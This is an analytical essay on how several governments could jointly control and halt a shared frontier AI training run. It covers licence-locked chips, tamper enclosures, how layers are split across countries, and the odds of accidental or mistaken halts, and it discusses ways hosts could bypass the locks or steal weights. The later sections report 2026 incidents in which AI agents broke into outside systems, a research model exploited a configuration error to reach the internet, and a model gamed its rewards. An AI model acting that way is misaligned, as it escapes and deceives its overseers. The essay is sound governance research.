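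Another of their options is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This protects chip owners from new demands, but it suits a shared training run poorly because the custodians could never tighten the rules after discovering a danger. Aarne and Petrie are doubtful about more general limits on future rules, since it is hard to define an abusive rule precisely enough for a chip to detect one. A minimum value for c would be much easier to define, as it is a single number. But if the designers made it permanent, the custodians could not lower it after one of them left the project or lost its key.

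Updates also have to reach the chips. Each licence can specify the oldest firmware it will work with, so a host that ignores an update loses its permission at the next renewal. An approver could still cheat, as described earlier, by secretly extending the old rules for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver could not produce two conflicting permissions. They leave the details to further research.

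### When someone opens the box

The guarantee processor and the AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with sensors. If the sensors detected a break-in, the device would wipe its secret keys. Petrie and colleagues add the option of permanently disabling the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

Wiping the keys protects the model and prevents the device from making false claims about its work, but a host might still be able to use the chip. The custodians of a shared run would probably want tampering to destroy the chip, even though a false alarm would then destroy a working one. Petrie and Aarne distinguish enclosures that show evidence of tampering from enclosures that respond to it. Evidence is enough to deter a government that wants to cheat in secret, but a host that seizes the chips has already broken the agreement in public, so its partners would learn little from the evidence.

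Enclosures that show tampering are easier to make than enclosures that resist it, and are likely to come first. The development plan in the same report gives them priority, and the authors hope to have them ready for use within one to three years. Ansari also argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering detectable, on the model of nuclear inspections. Detection is a sensible standard for a treaty between states that intend to stay in it, but it would not stop a government that had already sent soldiers into the data centre.

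Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate. A host that wants to continue training would have to pay that cost for every chip it needs. Ansari considers attacking thousands of chips one at a time economically implausible, even for a state. Stealing the model, however, may require breaking into only one device, as Aarne and Petrie point out. The host could therefore take a checkpoint to other machines that had no locks, even if the locks held on nearly every chip in the cluster.

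A host could also have the locks made faulty from the start, and Ansari regards a compromised supply chain as the more serious threat from states. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. If a supplier slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 10,000, the chance would be above 99.99 per cent, though the testers would still have to recognise the fault.

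They also suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, with the device locking if the outputs disagree. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's processor. But either processor could stop the chip by giving a wrong answer, which would again give each bloc a veto, this time one that bypasses the custodians' vote. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three processors and majority voting. One faulty or sabotaged processor could no longer stop the chip, but two compromised ones could keep it running.

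### What exists and what does not

Several of the parts needed to enforce the rule are already on sale. According to Ansari, the H100 has secret keys fused into it at manufacture and starts up only with validly signed firmware. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence. Petrie and Aarne mention hardened enclosures from IBM and Private Machines that hold the highest rating under an American standard for cryptographic equipment. However, these enclosures protect small security processors, and an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat that must escape through the casing.

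No one has combined the parts into one system. In April 2026 Ansari placed hardware off-switches in the category "requires R&D", for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and ranked control by several parties lower still. A FlexHEG prototype exists, but it measures a chip's power use from outside, which may help identify what the chip is doing but does not lock it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes expiring licences in its plan for a global pause but acknowledges that some of its hardware mechanisms are not ready for use.

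Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the system into new AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins serious work. This includes one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for frontier training. A manufacturer that started in October 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and autumn 2034. Ansari cites a similar earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread.

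A shared project could begin once it had enough new chips for its own run, without waiting for the whole market to adopt them. That would take perhaps one to four years of design work, plus manufacturing time. A host with a stolen checkpoint could still finish the training on older chips.

Adding separate parts to existing machines might take two to four years if the integration went smoothly. Petrie and Aarne think a development programme independent of the chip makers could produce a working version for $10 million to $100 million, a small fraction of the cost of the training run it would protect. The programme would still need cooperation from the firms that make the chips or operate the data centres.

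The quickest way to enforce the rule is a firmware update that makes existing chips require a licence. This gives less protection against physical attack. It also lets the manufacturer, which the voting rule leaves out, remove the licence check, because the chips accept any firmware with the manufacturer's signature. A government that could compel the manufacturer to do this would not need the other custodians' votes. Requiring the custodians to sign the firmware as well would prevent this, but the chip would have to check their signatures in its permanent start-up code, which means making new chips. For a training run on Nvidia hardware, that government is the United States, which under MacAskill's plan would also host half of the machines.

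## Does the way training is split across countries change who can really stop it?

How training is split across countries can matter more than the treaty in determining who can stop it. Even when a country's chips are licensed to run, the split determines whether they can do anything useful without the other countries. If every country has the whole model, any of them can carry on alone once it bypasses the locks on its chips. If each country has only some of the model's layers, the run needs all of them, so any host can stop it by switching off its machines, even under a treaty that requires three votes to halt.

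### A whole model in every country

The simplest way to split a training run across sites is data parallelism, in which each site trains a complete copy of the model on different data. At every step, the sites average the changes they calculated and each applies the result, so the copies stay identical.

A training step can't finish until every site has reported, so the run stalls if one of the five sites leaves. The stall is short because the other four each have a full copy of the model, and their engineers can restart from the last checkpoint without it.

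The site that left can also resume the run. Suppose five equal sites are 80 days into a 100-day run when one leaves. The other four would need 25 days to finish, and the one that left would need 100 on its own. A host with half the machines, like the United States in MacAskill's plan, would need 40.

A host that seizes the machines may not need to finish training the model. As *The Closing Window* points out, a model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which a two-gigabit-per-second connection could send to another building in a little over an hour. Getting the machines back would not undo the theft, because nobody could easily prove that every copy of the weights was gone.

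Whole copies of the model do have advantages for a shared project. Every host can test the model in its own laboratory and decide for itself whether the results justify a halt. Each country can also train on data that never leaves its territory. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) suggest in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this could help international cooperation.

### Sites that rarely synchronise

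Averaging at every step requires very fast connections. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model with 671 billion parameters (individual weights) this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

Low-communication training avoids most of that traffic. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500, but the copies drift apart between updates, so the model learns a little less from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. On the same curve, the factor for five sites would be about 1.4. A host that left and trained alone would avoid this loss, so in the example above it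 might finish in about 73 days instead of 100.

The original DiLoCo waits for every site each time it merges their updates. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this wait. A central program, the synchroniser, collects updates from the sites, merges them once at least K sites have reported, and sends the result back. It gives absent sites no weight in the merge. A site that has been away for a long time copies the current state from another site and rejoins.

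K is a continue threshold, the minimum number of sites that must respond for merging to go ahead. With five sites and K = 4, merging stops if two sites don't respond, just as two refusals would block a licence that needed four of five signatures. But the engineers normally set K to 1 because they wanted training to survive failures.

They also measured how much working time is lost with a high K. In one test, they trained a two-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds. With K = 8, the faster groups had to wait for the slower ones, and the system spent 84 per cent of its time on useful work. With K = 1, it spent 100 per cent, but the average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Giving slower groups a short grace period raised the score to 55.3 with no loss of working time. An engineer who looked only at these results would choose K = 1 with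 a grace period, and a government that then switched off its own site would stop only that site's share of the work.

In a run like this, a single country can halt the others only through a licence that needs all five signatures. The designers could also set K equal to c, but whoever operates the synchroniser could change K back unless the licence covered that software too.

The synchroniser is a separate control point. It holds the latest merged copy of the whole model, and a country that hosted all of it could stop the merging for everyone, though each site could keep training its own copy. Douillard, Rush and colleagues divide the synchroniser into one part per site and assume that a site's part keeps running when its AI chips fail. That assumption is reasonable when a chip breaks, but a government that withdrew could switch off both the chips and its site's part of the synchroniser.

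### Different layers in different countries

Model parallelism divides the model itself among the machines. One version, tensor parallelism, splits the calculations inside each layer and needs links so fast that engineers usually keep it within a single server. Another version, pipeline parallelism, gives each site a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and can work over long distances.

If five countries each hold a fifth of the model's layers, the first processes the text and passes its intermediate results to the second, and so on to the fifth. The fifth compares the model's output with the right answer and sends corrections back along the chain. If the third country leaves, the second has nowhere to send its results, and the remaining countries can't use their four fifths of the model until they replace the missing layers.

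This layout also limits what each host can learn about the model. Only the last country calculates the error, and no country can test the complete model in private. Custodians who want evidence of danger have to run the tests together, so any host can block a test by refusing to take part.

Engineers usually put each stage on several machines so that one failure does not stop the run. A host country's power to stop it therefore depends on where those machines are. A country that has every copy of the third stage can still stop the whole run, but if a second country also has a copy, both would have to act to stop the run at that stage.

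| Layout across five countries | Does the run stop if one site leaves? | Can one site go on alone? | Who holds a complete checkpoint? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole copies, synchronised at every step | Yes, until the others restart without it | Yes, at about a fifth of the speed | Every site |
| Whole copies, rare synchronisation, all must report | Yes, at the next synchronisation, until the others restart without it | Yes, at about a fifth of the speed or slightly faster | Every site |
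| Whole copies, rare synchronisation, absent sites skipped | No | Yes, at about a fifth of the speed or slightly faster | Every site, and the synchroniser |
| One stage per country | Yes | No | No site, unless someone collects all the stages |
| Each stage in two countries | No, but it stops if both holders of a stage leave | No | No site, unless someone collects all the stages |

The table assumes equal sites and leaves out the licence. While the locks hold, a licensed run needs both permission and a working set of sites, so the real halt threshold depends on whichever is easier to withhold. Under a 3-of-5 licence with one stage per country, the treaty requires three refusals to stop the run, but a single host can stop it by shutting down its site. If the locks fail, only the way training is split across countries still restrains the hosts. If every host also has the whole model, the treaty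 gives no protection, even if it grants every custodian a veto.

Splitting a model's layers across countries gives no power to a custodian that hosts no machines. Such a custodian can refuse to sign a licence, but it has no stage to withdraw. A project that relied only on split layers would leave the decision to stop training to the hosts.

### Choosing a threshold by placing the layers

Designers could arrange the stages so that the layout follows the same rule as the treaty. If the treaty lets any two of five countries halt the run and any four continue it, the designers could cut the model into ten stages, one for each pair of countries, and give both members of each pair a copy of their stage. Two countries that leave together take the only copies of the stage they share, so the run stops. If only one leaves, each of its four stages still has another holder, so the run continues, at about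 80 per cent of its former speed if the remaining countries can move chips between their stages.

For a 3-of-5 rule, the designers would make one stage for each of the ten possible groups of three. Cryptographers divide keys the same way and call the method replicated secret sharing.

A layout like this enforces the threshold without any licence, and a firmware update can't simply lower it. The layout has two serious weaknesses. First, a host that copies its stages to an ally lowers the threshold for good. Second, under the 4-of-5 version, three countries already hold nine of the ten stages, and they might be able to train a replacement for the tenth for far less than a new model would cost. By contrast, three people with too few shares of a secret key learn nothing about the key.

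### What engineers have demonstrated

Large companies already train single models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the companies have not published the distances between the sites. Epoch AI describes Microsoft, Google and others building linked sites of about a gigawatt each, which would let a company split a ten-gigawatt run into ten parts.

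In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of two to five gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In tests where the team deliberately caused failures, training continued after entire sites were lost. Google did all of this work itself, within the United States.

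Training over the public internet has reached larger models and involved many more owners. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by at least 70 participants who could join and leave freely. Each had a full copy of the model and at least eight high-end chips. They spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates for every 20 minutes of computing, so communication took only about 5.5 per cent of the time.

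An average of 17 participants, out of a maximum of 20, contributed to each round. When participation fell, the developers lengthened the training schedule and continued the run. They also published checkpoints from during and after training, so anyone could continue training from one of them. According to *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, people would have been pleased to use the resulting model in 2023 or 2024.

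Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, tested split layers at a smaller scale. Their company, Pluralis, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, split into seven stages, on 330 machines belonging to contributors, most of them with consumer graphics chips. They compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, machines left 607 times and joined 669 times, but training kept up its speed because the software rerouted work around missing machines. The run processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster, so the same training would take about 1.6 times as much computing power.

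Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights within each stage and saved the checkpoints, so the company could have put all seven stages together. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, but that was true of ordinary contributors because each had only one stage. Pluralis could also have stopped the run by switching its machines off. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised and depended on specific Pluralis machines. A project with five governments would have to decide who does these jobs, since a country that did them for every stage could end up with both the whole model and the power to stop training on its own.

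In September 2026 Pluralis tested a newer version on a 13-billion-parameter model. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, machines in that run passed their results directly to one another instead of through central programs. This removes one control point. Kryś and colleagues worry that such changes could lead to a network with no central coordinator, which might have no obvious place to shut it down from.

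At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest conventional ones. Governments could build much better connections than volunteers have. Slow links should also hinder training with split layers less as models grow, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing. But nobody has shown that split-layer training works between countries near frontier scale, and the published work on training with whole copies of the model is further along.

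Some training runs have crossed borders, including the 2024 run of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on chips on several continents. Contributors to these runs over the internet could withdraw their own machines, but they had no keys or votes that could stop everyone else. No published run has put a model under the shared custody of several governments.

### Making stolen layers useless

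Splitting the layers protects the model only if nobody collects them all. In an open network, a thief could join repeatedly under different names and collect a new set of layers each time. In a training run shared by governments, a host might use spies to obtain its partners' layers one by one.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which the stages keep changing so that parts taken at different times do not fit together. Suppose two countries hold one number each, 6 and 5, and the model depends only on their product, 30. The countries pick a random number, say 2. The first multiplies by it and the second divides, which gives 12 and 2.5, and the product is still 30. Later they do the same with 4, and hold 48 and 0.625. Someone who took the 12 before this change and the 0.625 after it would get a product of 7.5 instead of 30.

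Someone who stole the 12 before the second change and the 0.625 after it would get the wrong product, 7.5. To correct it, they would need the 4, which both countries have deleted. In the real scheme, the numbers are large tables of weights and the multipliers are random matrices, usually rotations.

Long and colleagues found that the changes added 1.6 per cent to training time and did not make the model worse. They also simulated a thief who stole every layer of a one-billion-parameter model, each at a different time. At first the reassembled model was no better than an untrained one. Repairing it took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch.

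That figure may be too high for a run split across five countries. In the test, every layer was its own stage, so the thief had to repair every join between layers. A model cut into five stages has only four joins between countries, and repairing those might take much less work. Long and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations on single machines. They also assume that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls a small fraction of the machines, which would not be true of a host with half the hardware.

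The scheme would also make oversight harder. Long and colleagues warn that it prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and suggest that participants monitor the model's behaviour together. The concern about disabling applies mainly to open networks with many copies of every stage, since with one stage per country any host can still stop the model. The hosts still could not inspect the whole model for signs of danger unless they agreed to combine its parts.

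### Encrypting and dividing the checkpoints

Custodians can also encrypt the saved checkpoints and divide the key, as MacAskill proposes for the weights, but that protects the model only in storage. During training, a chip has to multiply the model's weights by the data and then adjust them, and in practice it needs the weights in readable form. It is possible to calculate with encrypted numbers, but Long and colleagues consider such cryptographic protection too expensive at scale. If every host holds a whole copy, each therefore has a complete, readable model in its building for as long as the run lasts, and only the chips' own defences keep the host from copying it.

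Splitting the layers across countries reduces this exposure, because each host's chips hold only part of the model. It also makes backups more important, because if each country saves only its own stage, a fire in one country or its departure could mean losing a fifth of the model and leave the rest useless.

The countries could therefore store encrypted copies of one another's stages, all saved at the same moment so that they fit together, and divide the key among all five. If any four shares could decrypt the copies, the other four countries could restart the run after one host left, and doing so would give them the whole decrypted model. Requiring all five shares would prevent both, but an accident in one country could then end the run.

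## How often would the run stop by accident?

A custodian would fail to sign in time far more often than it would lose its key in a fire. Its server might crash, the official who approves renewals might be ill, or a caretaker government might doubt that it had the authority to sign. The chips would stop just as if the custodian had refused, because in either case they receive no signature. How often the chips stopped this way would depend mainly on c, the number of signatures a renewal needs.

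Suppose each of n custodians signs a given renewal with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least c of them sign is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = c to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i custodians out of n. Engineers use the same formula for any system that works as long as k of its n parts do.

Take five custodians who renew a one-day licence every day, each with a 99 per cent chance of signing on time. All five sign with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.099 per cent. Exactly four sign with probability 5 × 0.99⁴ × 0.01, or 4.803 per cent. A rule that needs all five signatures therefore fails on 4.9 per cent of days, and a rule that needs four fails on 0.098 per cent. The chance of completing a 90-day run without a lapse is P⁹⁰:

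| Signatures needed (c) | Chance of a lapse per renewal | Average lapses in 90 days | Chance of 90 days without a lapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.4 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.098% | 0.09 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.0009 | 99.9% |

Removing each signer's power to stop the run alone makes accidental lapses 50 times rarer. Requiring three signatures instead of four makes them about 100 times rarer again, but stopping the run then takes three refusals.

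The 99 per cent figure is only an assumption, because nobody has measured how reliably governments would sign such renewals. It allows each custodian to miss three or four days a year. If each signed only 95 per cent of the time, the chance of 90 days without a lapse would be practically zero with five signatures required, 13 per cent with four and 90 per cent with three. For a unanimous rule to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 90 days, each custodian could miss only about one day in twelve years.

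Software that signed automatically might be that reliable, but it would keep approving the run even when nobody was in office to refuse. A custodian that wanted its signature to reflect a judgment about the run would therefore need a person to check the evidence, at least occasionally.

### Longer licences, deputies and spare keys

A longer licence gives custodians fewer chances to miss a renewal. A 90-day run needs 13 seven-day licences instead of 90 one-day licences. Early renewal helps more. If the custodians renew a two-day licence every day, the run stops only when two renewals in a row fail.

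Each custodian can also appoint a deputy who signs when the usual official can't. If the deputy is equally reliable and fails independently, the chance that the custodian fails to sign falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

| Arrangement | 90 days without a lapse, all five must sign | 90 days without a lapse, four must sign | Longest wait for a halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-day licence, renewed daily | 1% | 92% | 1 day |
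| Seven-day licence, renewed weekly | 52% | 98.7% | 7 days |
| Two-day licence, renewed daily | 81% | 99.99% | 2 days |
| Three-day licence, renewed daily | 99% | Over 99.99% | 3 days |
| One-day licence, with deputies | 96% | Over 99.99% | 1 day |

The figures for early renewal are too optimistic, because they assume that a custodian who misses today is no more likely than usual to miss tomorrow. A crashed server may be working again by the next morning, but a government that has lost its parliamentary majority probably won't have regained it. Suppose instead that each custodian misses ten consecutive days in every 1,000, which is still 1 per cent of the time. Under a unanimous rule, the chance of 90 days without a lapse is about 64 per cent, whether the licence lasts one day or three. A seven-day licence with daily renewal wouldn't prevent these lapses either, but it would shorten each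 one from about ten days to three or four.

Before the custodians choose the length of the licence, they therefore need to know how long absences usually last. If nearly all absences are shorter than two days, a three-day licence would cover them, and a longer one would only delay a deliberate halt.

Deputies can make the licence harder to refuse, though they don't lengthen it. A government that decides to stop the run has to reach both officials before either signs. If the deputy signs whenever the first official is silent, a host that detained or cut off the first official would still get the signature.

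If a custodian loses its key and has no spare copy, a 4-of-5 rule in effect becomes 4-of-4, and the chance of completing 90 days without a lapse drops from 92 per cent to 3 per cent. A spare restores the original odds without lengthening the licence. As with deputies, though, a custodian that refuses to sign must make sure nobody else signs with the spare.

The project could instead admit a sixth custodian and still require five signatures. The run would then have an 88 per cent chance of getting through 90 days, compared with 1 per cent if there were five custodians and all had to sign. Because any five signatures would be enough, the run would continue even if one custodian was absent or refused to sign.

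A higher threshold for restarting makes accidental stops last longer. Suppose renewal takes four of five custodians' signatures, and the run stops because two custodians are absent, one for two more days and the other for six. If a restart also takes four signatures, the run can resume after two days. If it takes all five, the run can't resume for six days, even if the last custodian has no objection.

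### When several custodians fall silent together

The formula holds only if the custodians fail independently, and they often wouldn't. If all five use the same signing program, one faulty update can stop them all from signing. Custodians in two neighbouring countries may depend on the same undersea cable. In a diplomatic crisis, governments may recall the staff who handle renewals, even if no government has decided to refuse.

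Shared failures matter most where the independent risk is tiny. Under a 3-of-5 rule, independent absences would cause a lapse about once in 280 years of daily renewals. If some shared fault silenced three custodians for a day once every ten years, lapses would be almost 30 times as frequent, and the chance of a 90-day run without one would fall from 99.9 per cent to about 97.5 per cent. Making each custodian's own equipment more reliable would barely reduce this risk. Having the custodians use different software and network routes would help more.

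A unanimous rule causes fewer lapses when absences coincide, because five custodians who miss the same day cause one lapse instead of five. If all five always miss the same days, every threshold gives a 40 per cent chance of completing 90 days. With independent absences, the chance is 1 per cent under the unanimous rule and 92 per cent under the 4-of-5 rule.

The licence also has to reach the machines. Suppose five host countries each hold one stage of the model, so the run needs all five, and each is independently cut off on 1 per cent of days. At least one will be cut off on 4.9 per cent of days, which stops the run even if the treaty requires only three signatures. Splitting the layers this way makes accidental stops as frequent as they would be if all five countries had to sign. A longer licence would keep the chips in a disconnected country switched on, but they still couldn't exchange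 results with the other stages.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese technology company uses the binomial formula above to decide how many spare machines to keep ready. The company assumes that machines fail independently and keeps enough spares for 99 per cent of cases, which means four for a cluster of 1,024 machines. But a failed network switch can take out 32 machines at once, so when the researchers estimated restart times, they treated switch failures as a separate case with a fixed probability of 1 per cent. Custodians could do the same for shared outages, though they would have much less data for choosing the probability.

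### How often large runs stop anyway

Training runs already stop often for technical reasons. According to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta recorded more than 40 interruptions in two weeks while training its OPT model on 992 chips. Meta later trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips for 54 days. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's report that interruptions occurred every 2.78 hours on average, which comes to about 466 over the run.

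More recent software has greatly reduced the training time lost to these interruptions. Wan and colleagues followed two of ByteDance's own training runs on 9,600 chips. A three-month run had 175 incidents, or about two a day, and a one-month run had 125, or about four a day. These counts include 51 restarts that engineers chose to make, mostly to install better code. ByteDance, which built the system, reports that the three-month run still spent up to 97 per cent of its time on productive training, though the share fell slightly late in the run as failures became more frequent.

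Most recoveries were quick. After an error in the chips' computing software, the most common kind of failure on ByteDance's platform, training restarted on average 93 seconds after the system located the fault. Invalid numbers in the calculation were much harder to trace and took 71 minutes on average, and two hours at worst. The system can also save a checkpoint after every training step, which slows training by less than 1 per cent, so a sudden stop loses almost no finished work. Engineers elsewhere often save only about every half hour.

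A 90-day run that is working 97 per cent of the time loses 2.7 days to technical trouble. If every missed renewal stops the run for a full day, a unanimous rule with five custodians who each renew on time 99 per cent of the time would add another 4.4 days on average. A 4-of-5 rule would add about two hours, and a 3-of-5 rule just over a minute. Letting one custodian stop the run could therefore lose more time to accidents than all the hardware and software faults combined, while requiring two to stop it would add almost no delay, provided that custodians rarely fail together.

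The two kinds of interruption can also make each other worse. In Petrie's design, a chip loses its permission whenever it loses power. If every interruption of the Llama 3 run had required fresh signatures from five custodians, each 99 per cent likely to respond, one request in 20 would have failed, or one every two or three days. A software restart would leave the permission intact, but ByteDance's system resolved about three quarters of the incidents in the two runs by removing suspect machines and restarting on spares. It keeps those spares in a low-power sleep. A licensed cluster would have to keep the locks powered during that sleep, or the spares would wake up without permission to run.

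### What an idle day costs

Wan and colleagues mention a cluster of 100,000 chips that xAI has built. Leaving a cluster of that size idle for a day wastes 2.4 million chip-hours, which comes to $7.2 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Renting the chips for a 90-day run would cost about $650 million. Over that run, accidental lapses would cost about $32 million under the unanimous rule and $600,000 under the 4-of-5 rule. All of these costs are proportional to the rental price.

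No company has published the cost of its own idle chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put a related expense, the computing OpenAI used to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents, at $4 million to $15 million.

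A stop wastes less if the chips can do other work in the meantime. Fortune reports that OpenAI's other research and its work on customer products continued during its pause. Custodians could allow the same if the locks could distinguish the shared run from other work. Slowing the chips instead of stopping them would preserve very little training. Ansari describes a scheme in which chips with an expired licence drop to 1 per cent of their normal speed. At that rate, a full day yields about 14 minutes' worth of training.

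### How long deliberate stops lasted in 2026

Several AI companies stopped some of their training on purpose in 2026, and those stops lasted far longer than the technical interruptions. During a security test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

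OpenAI held its largest reinforcement-learning run back for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It had restarted other work in stages, checking each workload separately. Custodians could restart work this way only if their licences covered particular workloads.

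OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training.

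Anthropic, a rival company, says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks over the summer. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed human review or better monitoring software.

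In each case, one company decided both when to stop and when to restart, so the pauses give some idea of how long engineers need to investigate and fix a problem, but not how long five governments would need to agree that the fix was good enough. Eleven days is already 12 per cent of a 90-day run, four times the share that ByteDance lost to technical faults.

A deliberate stop can also mean losing training already done, on top of the time the machines stand idle. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards. It went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and discarded three days of training. Custodians who halted a run on similar evidence might have to do the same, and they would lose more training the later they noticed the problem.

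According to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company later delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No chips had to stop partway through a run, so Anthropic avoided the cost of an interruption. Amodei still called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Governments that shared a run and had a rival outside the project would have the same reason to worry about a long stop, even if the idle chips cost them nothing.

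## When should one custodian be able to overrule the rest?

A custodian may misread a test result and choose to stop a harmless run, which is a false halt. In a missed halt, a dangerous run continues because too few custodians noticed the danger. Lowering h, the number of custodians needed to stop the run, makes missed halts rarer and false halts more common. The right h depends largely on how likely a run is to be dangerous and how much worse a missed halt would be than a false one.

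### Five custodians review the evidence

Suppose five custodians each review the evidence before renewing the licence. Each has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm if the run is safe, and a 70 per cent chance of spotting the danger if it is dangerous. Each judges independently and refuses to sign only if it thinks the run is dangerous.

If one refusal halts the run, the custodians halt a safe run by mistake 4.9 per cent of the time, the same rate as for accidental lapses under a unanimous rule. A dangerous run continues only if all five miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. The binomial formula used for accidental lapses gives the figures for higher thresholds:

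| Refusals needed to halt (h) | False halt, if the run is safe | Missed halt, if it is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.098% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 16.3% |

To choose between these rules, let o be the odds of danger before the review, M the loss from a missed halt and F the loss from a false one. Lowering h from three to one adds 4.9 percentage points of false halts and removes 16.1 points of missed halts. The change is worth making when

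o × 0.161 × M > 0.049 × F, or M/F > 0.305/o

At odds of 1 to 1,000, letting one custodian halt the run is better than requiring three only if a missed halt is at least 305 times as bad as a false one.

That comparison leaves out h = 2, which is often better than both. By the same method and at the same odds, requiring two refusals is the best of the three rules when a missed halt is between about 7 and 1,694 times as bad as a false one. Requiring three is best below that range, and requiring one is best above it.

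The cost of idle chips alone would rarely justify requiring a second custodian to agree to a halt, so the argument for that requirement has to depend on other harms from stopping. If a false halt idles a cluster of 100,000 chips for one day, it costs $7.2 million at the rental price assumed earlier, and letting one custodian halt training is best when a missed halt would cost more than about $12 billion. If the false halt lasts two weeks, that figure rises to about $171 billion. A disaster caused by a very powerful AI system could easily cost more than that.

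Repeated reviews strengthen that case. Over 13 weekly reviews, a safe run has a 48 per cent chance of at least one false halt if any custodian can stop it, and a 1.3 per cent chance if two must agree. A danger that the custodians miss one week may still be there the next. If halting takes three refusals and the custodians examine fresh evidence each time, the chance that they miss the danger falls from 16.3 per cent after one review to 2.7 per cent after two. The second review helps little if the model can do irreversible harm in the first week.

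### Why a lone alarm can be weak evidence

The 1,694 figure is high, even though custodians rarely raise false alarms, because the other custodians' silence is evidence that the run is safe. In the example, an alarm is 70 times as likely if the run is dangerous as if it is safe. But a custodian stays silent 30 per cent of the time when there is danger and 99 per cent of the time when there isn't, so each silence multiplies the odds of danger by 0.3/0.99, or about 0.30.

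One alarm and four silences multiply the odds of danger by 70 × 0.303⁴, which is 0.59. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 before the review, they are now about 0.6 to 1,000, so an observer who hears all five verdicts should be slightly less worried than before, even though one custodian is alarmed. Two alarms and three silences multiply the odds by 136, which, from the same starting point, raises the chance of danger to about 12 per cent.

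This calculation assumes that the four silent custodians had a real chance to see the danger. If the alarmed custodian has evidence that the others never saw, their silence isn't evidence of safety, and the alarm raises the odds to 70 to 1,000. Halting is then worthwhile once a missed halt is about 14 times as bad as a false one. A government is in roughly this position if its spies have learned that someone is sabotaging the run but it can't reveal how it knows. I think this is the best argument for letting one custodian act alone.

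A lone alarm also deserves more weight when custodians are bad at spotting danger, because the others' silence is less reassuring. If each custodian noticed only 40 per cent of real dangers, letting any one of them halt training would be best above a ratio of 185 instead of 1,694.

### Committees and the number of members

Economists have studied this trade-off in companies that accept or reject projects. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models a committee of n members that accepts a project if at least k approve. The threshold k corresponds to c, the number of signatures needed to continue. Rejecting a good project corresponds to a false halt, and accepting a bad one to a missed halt.

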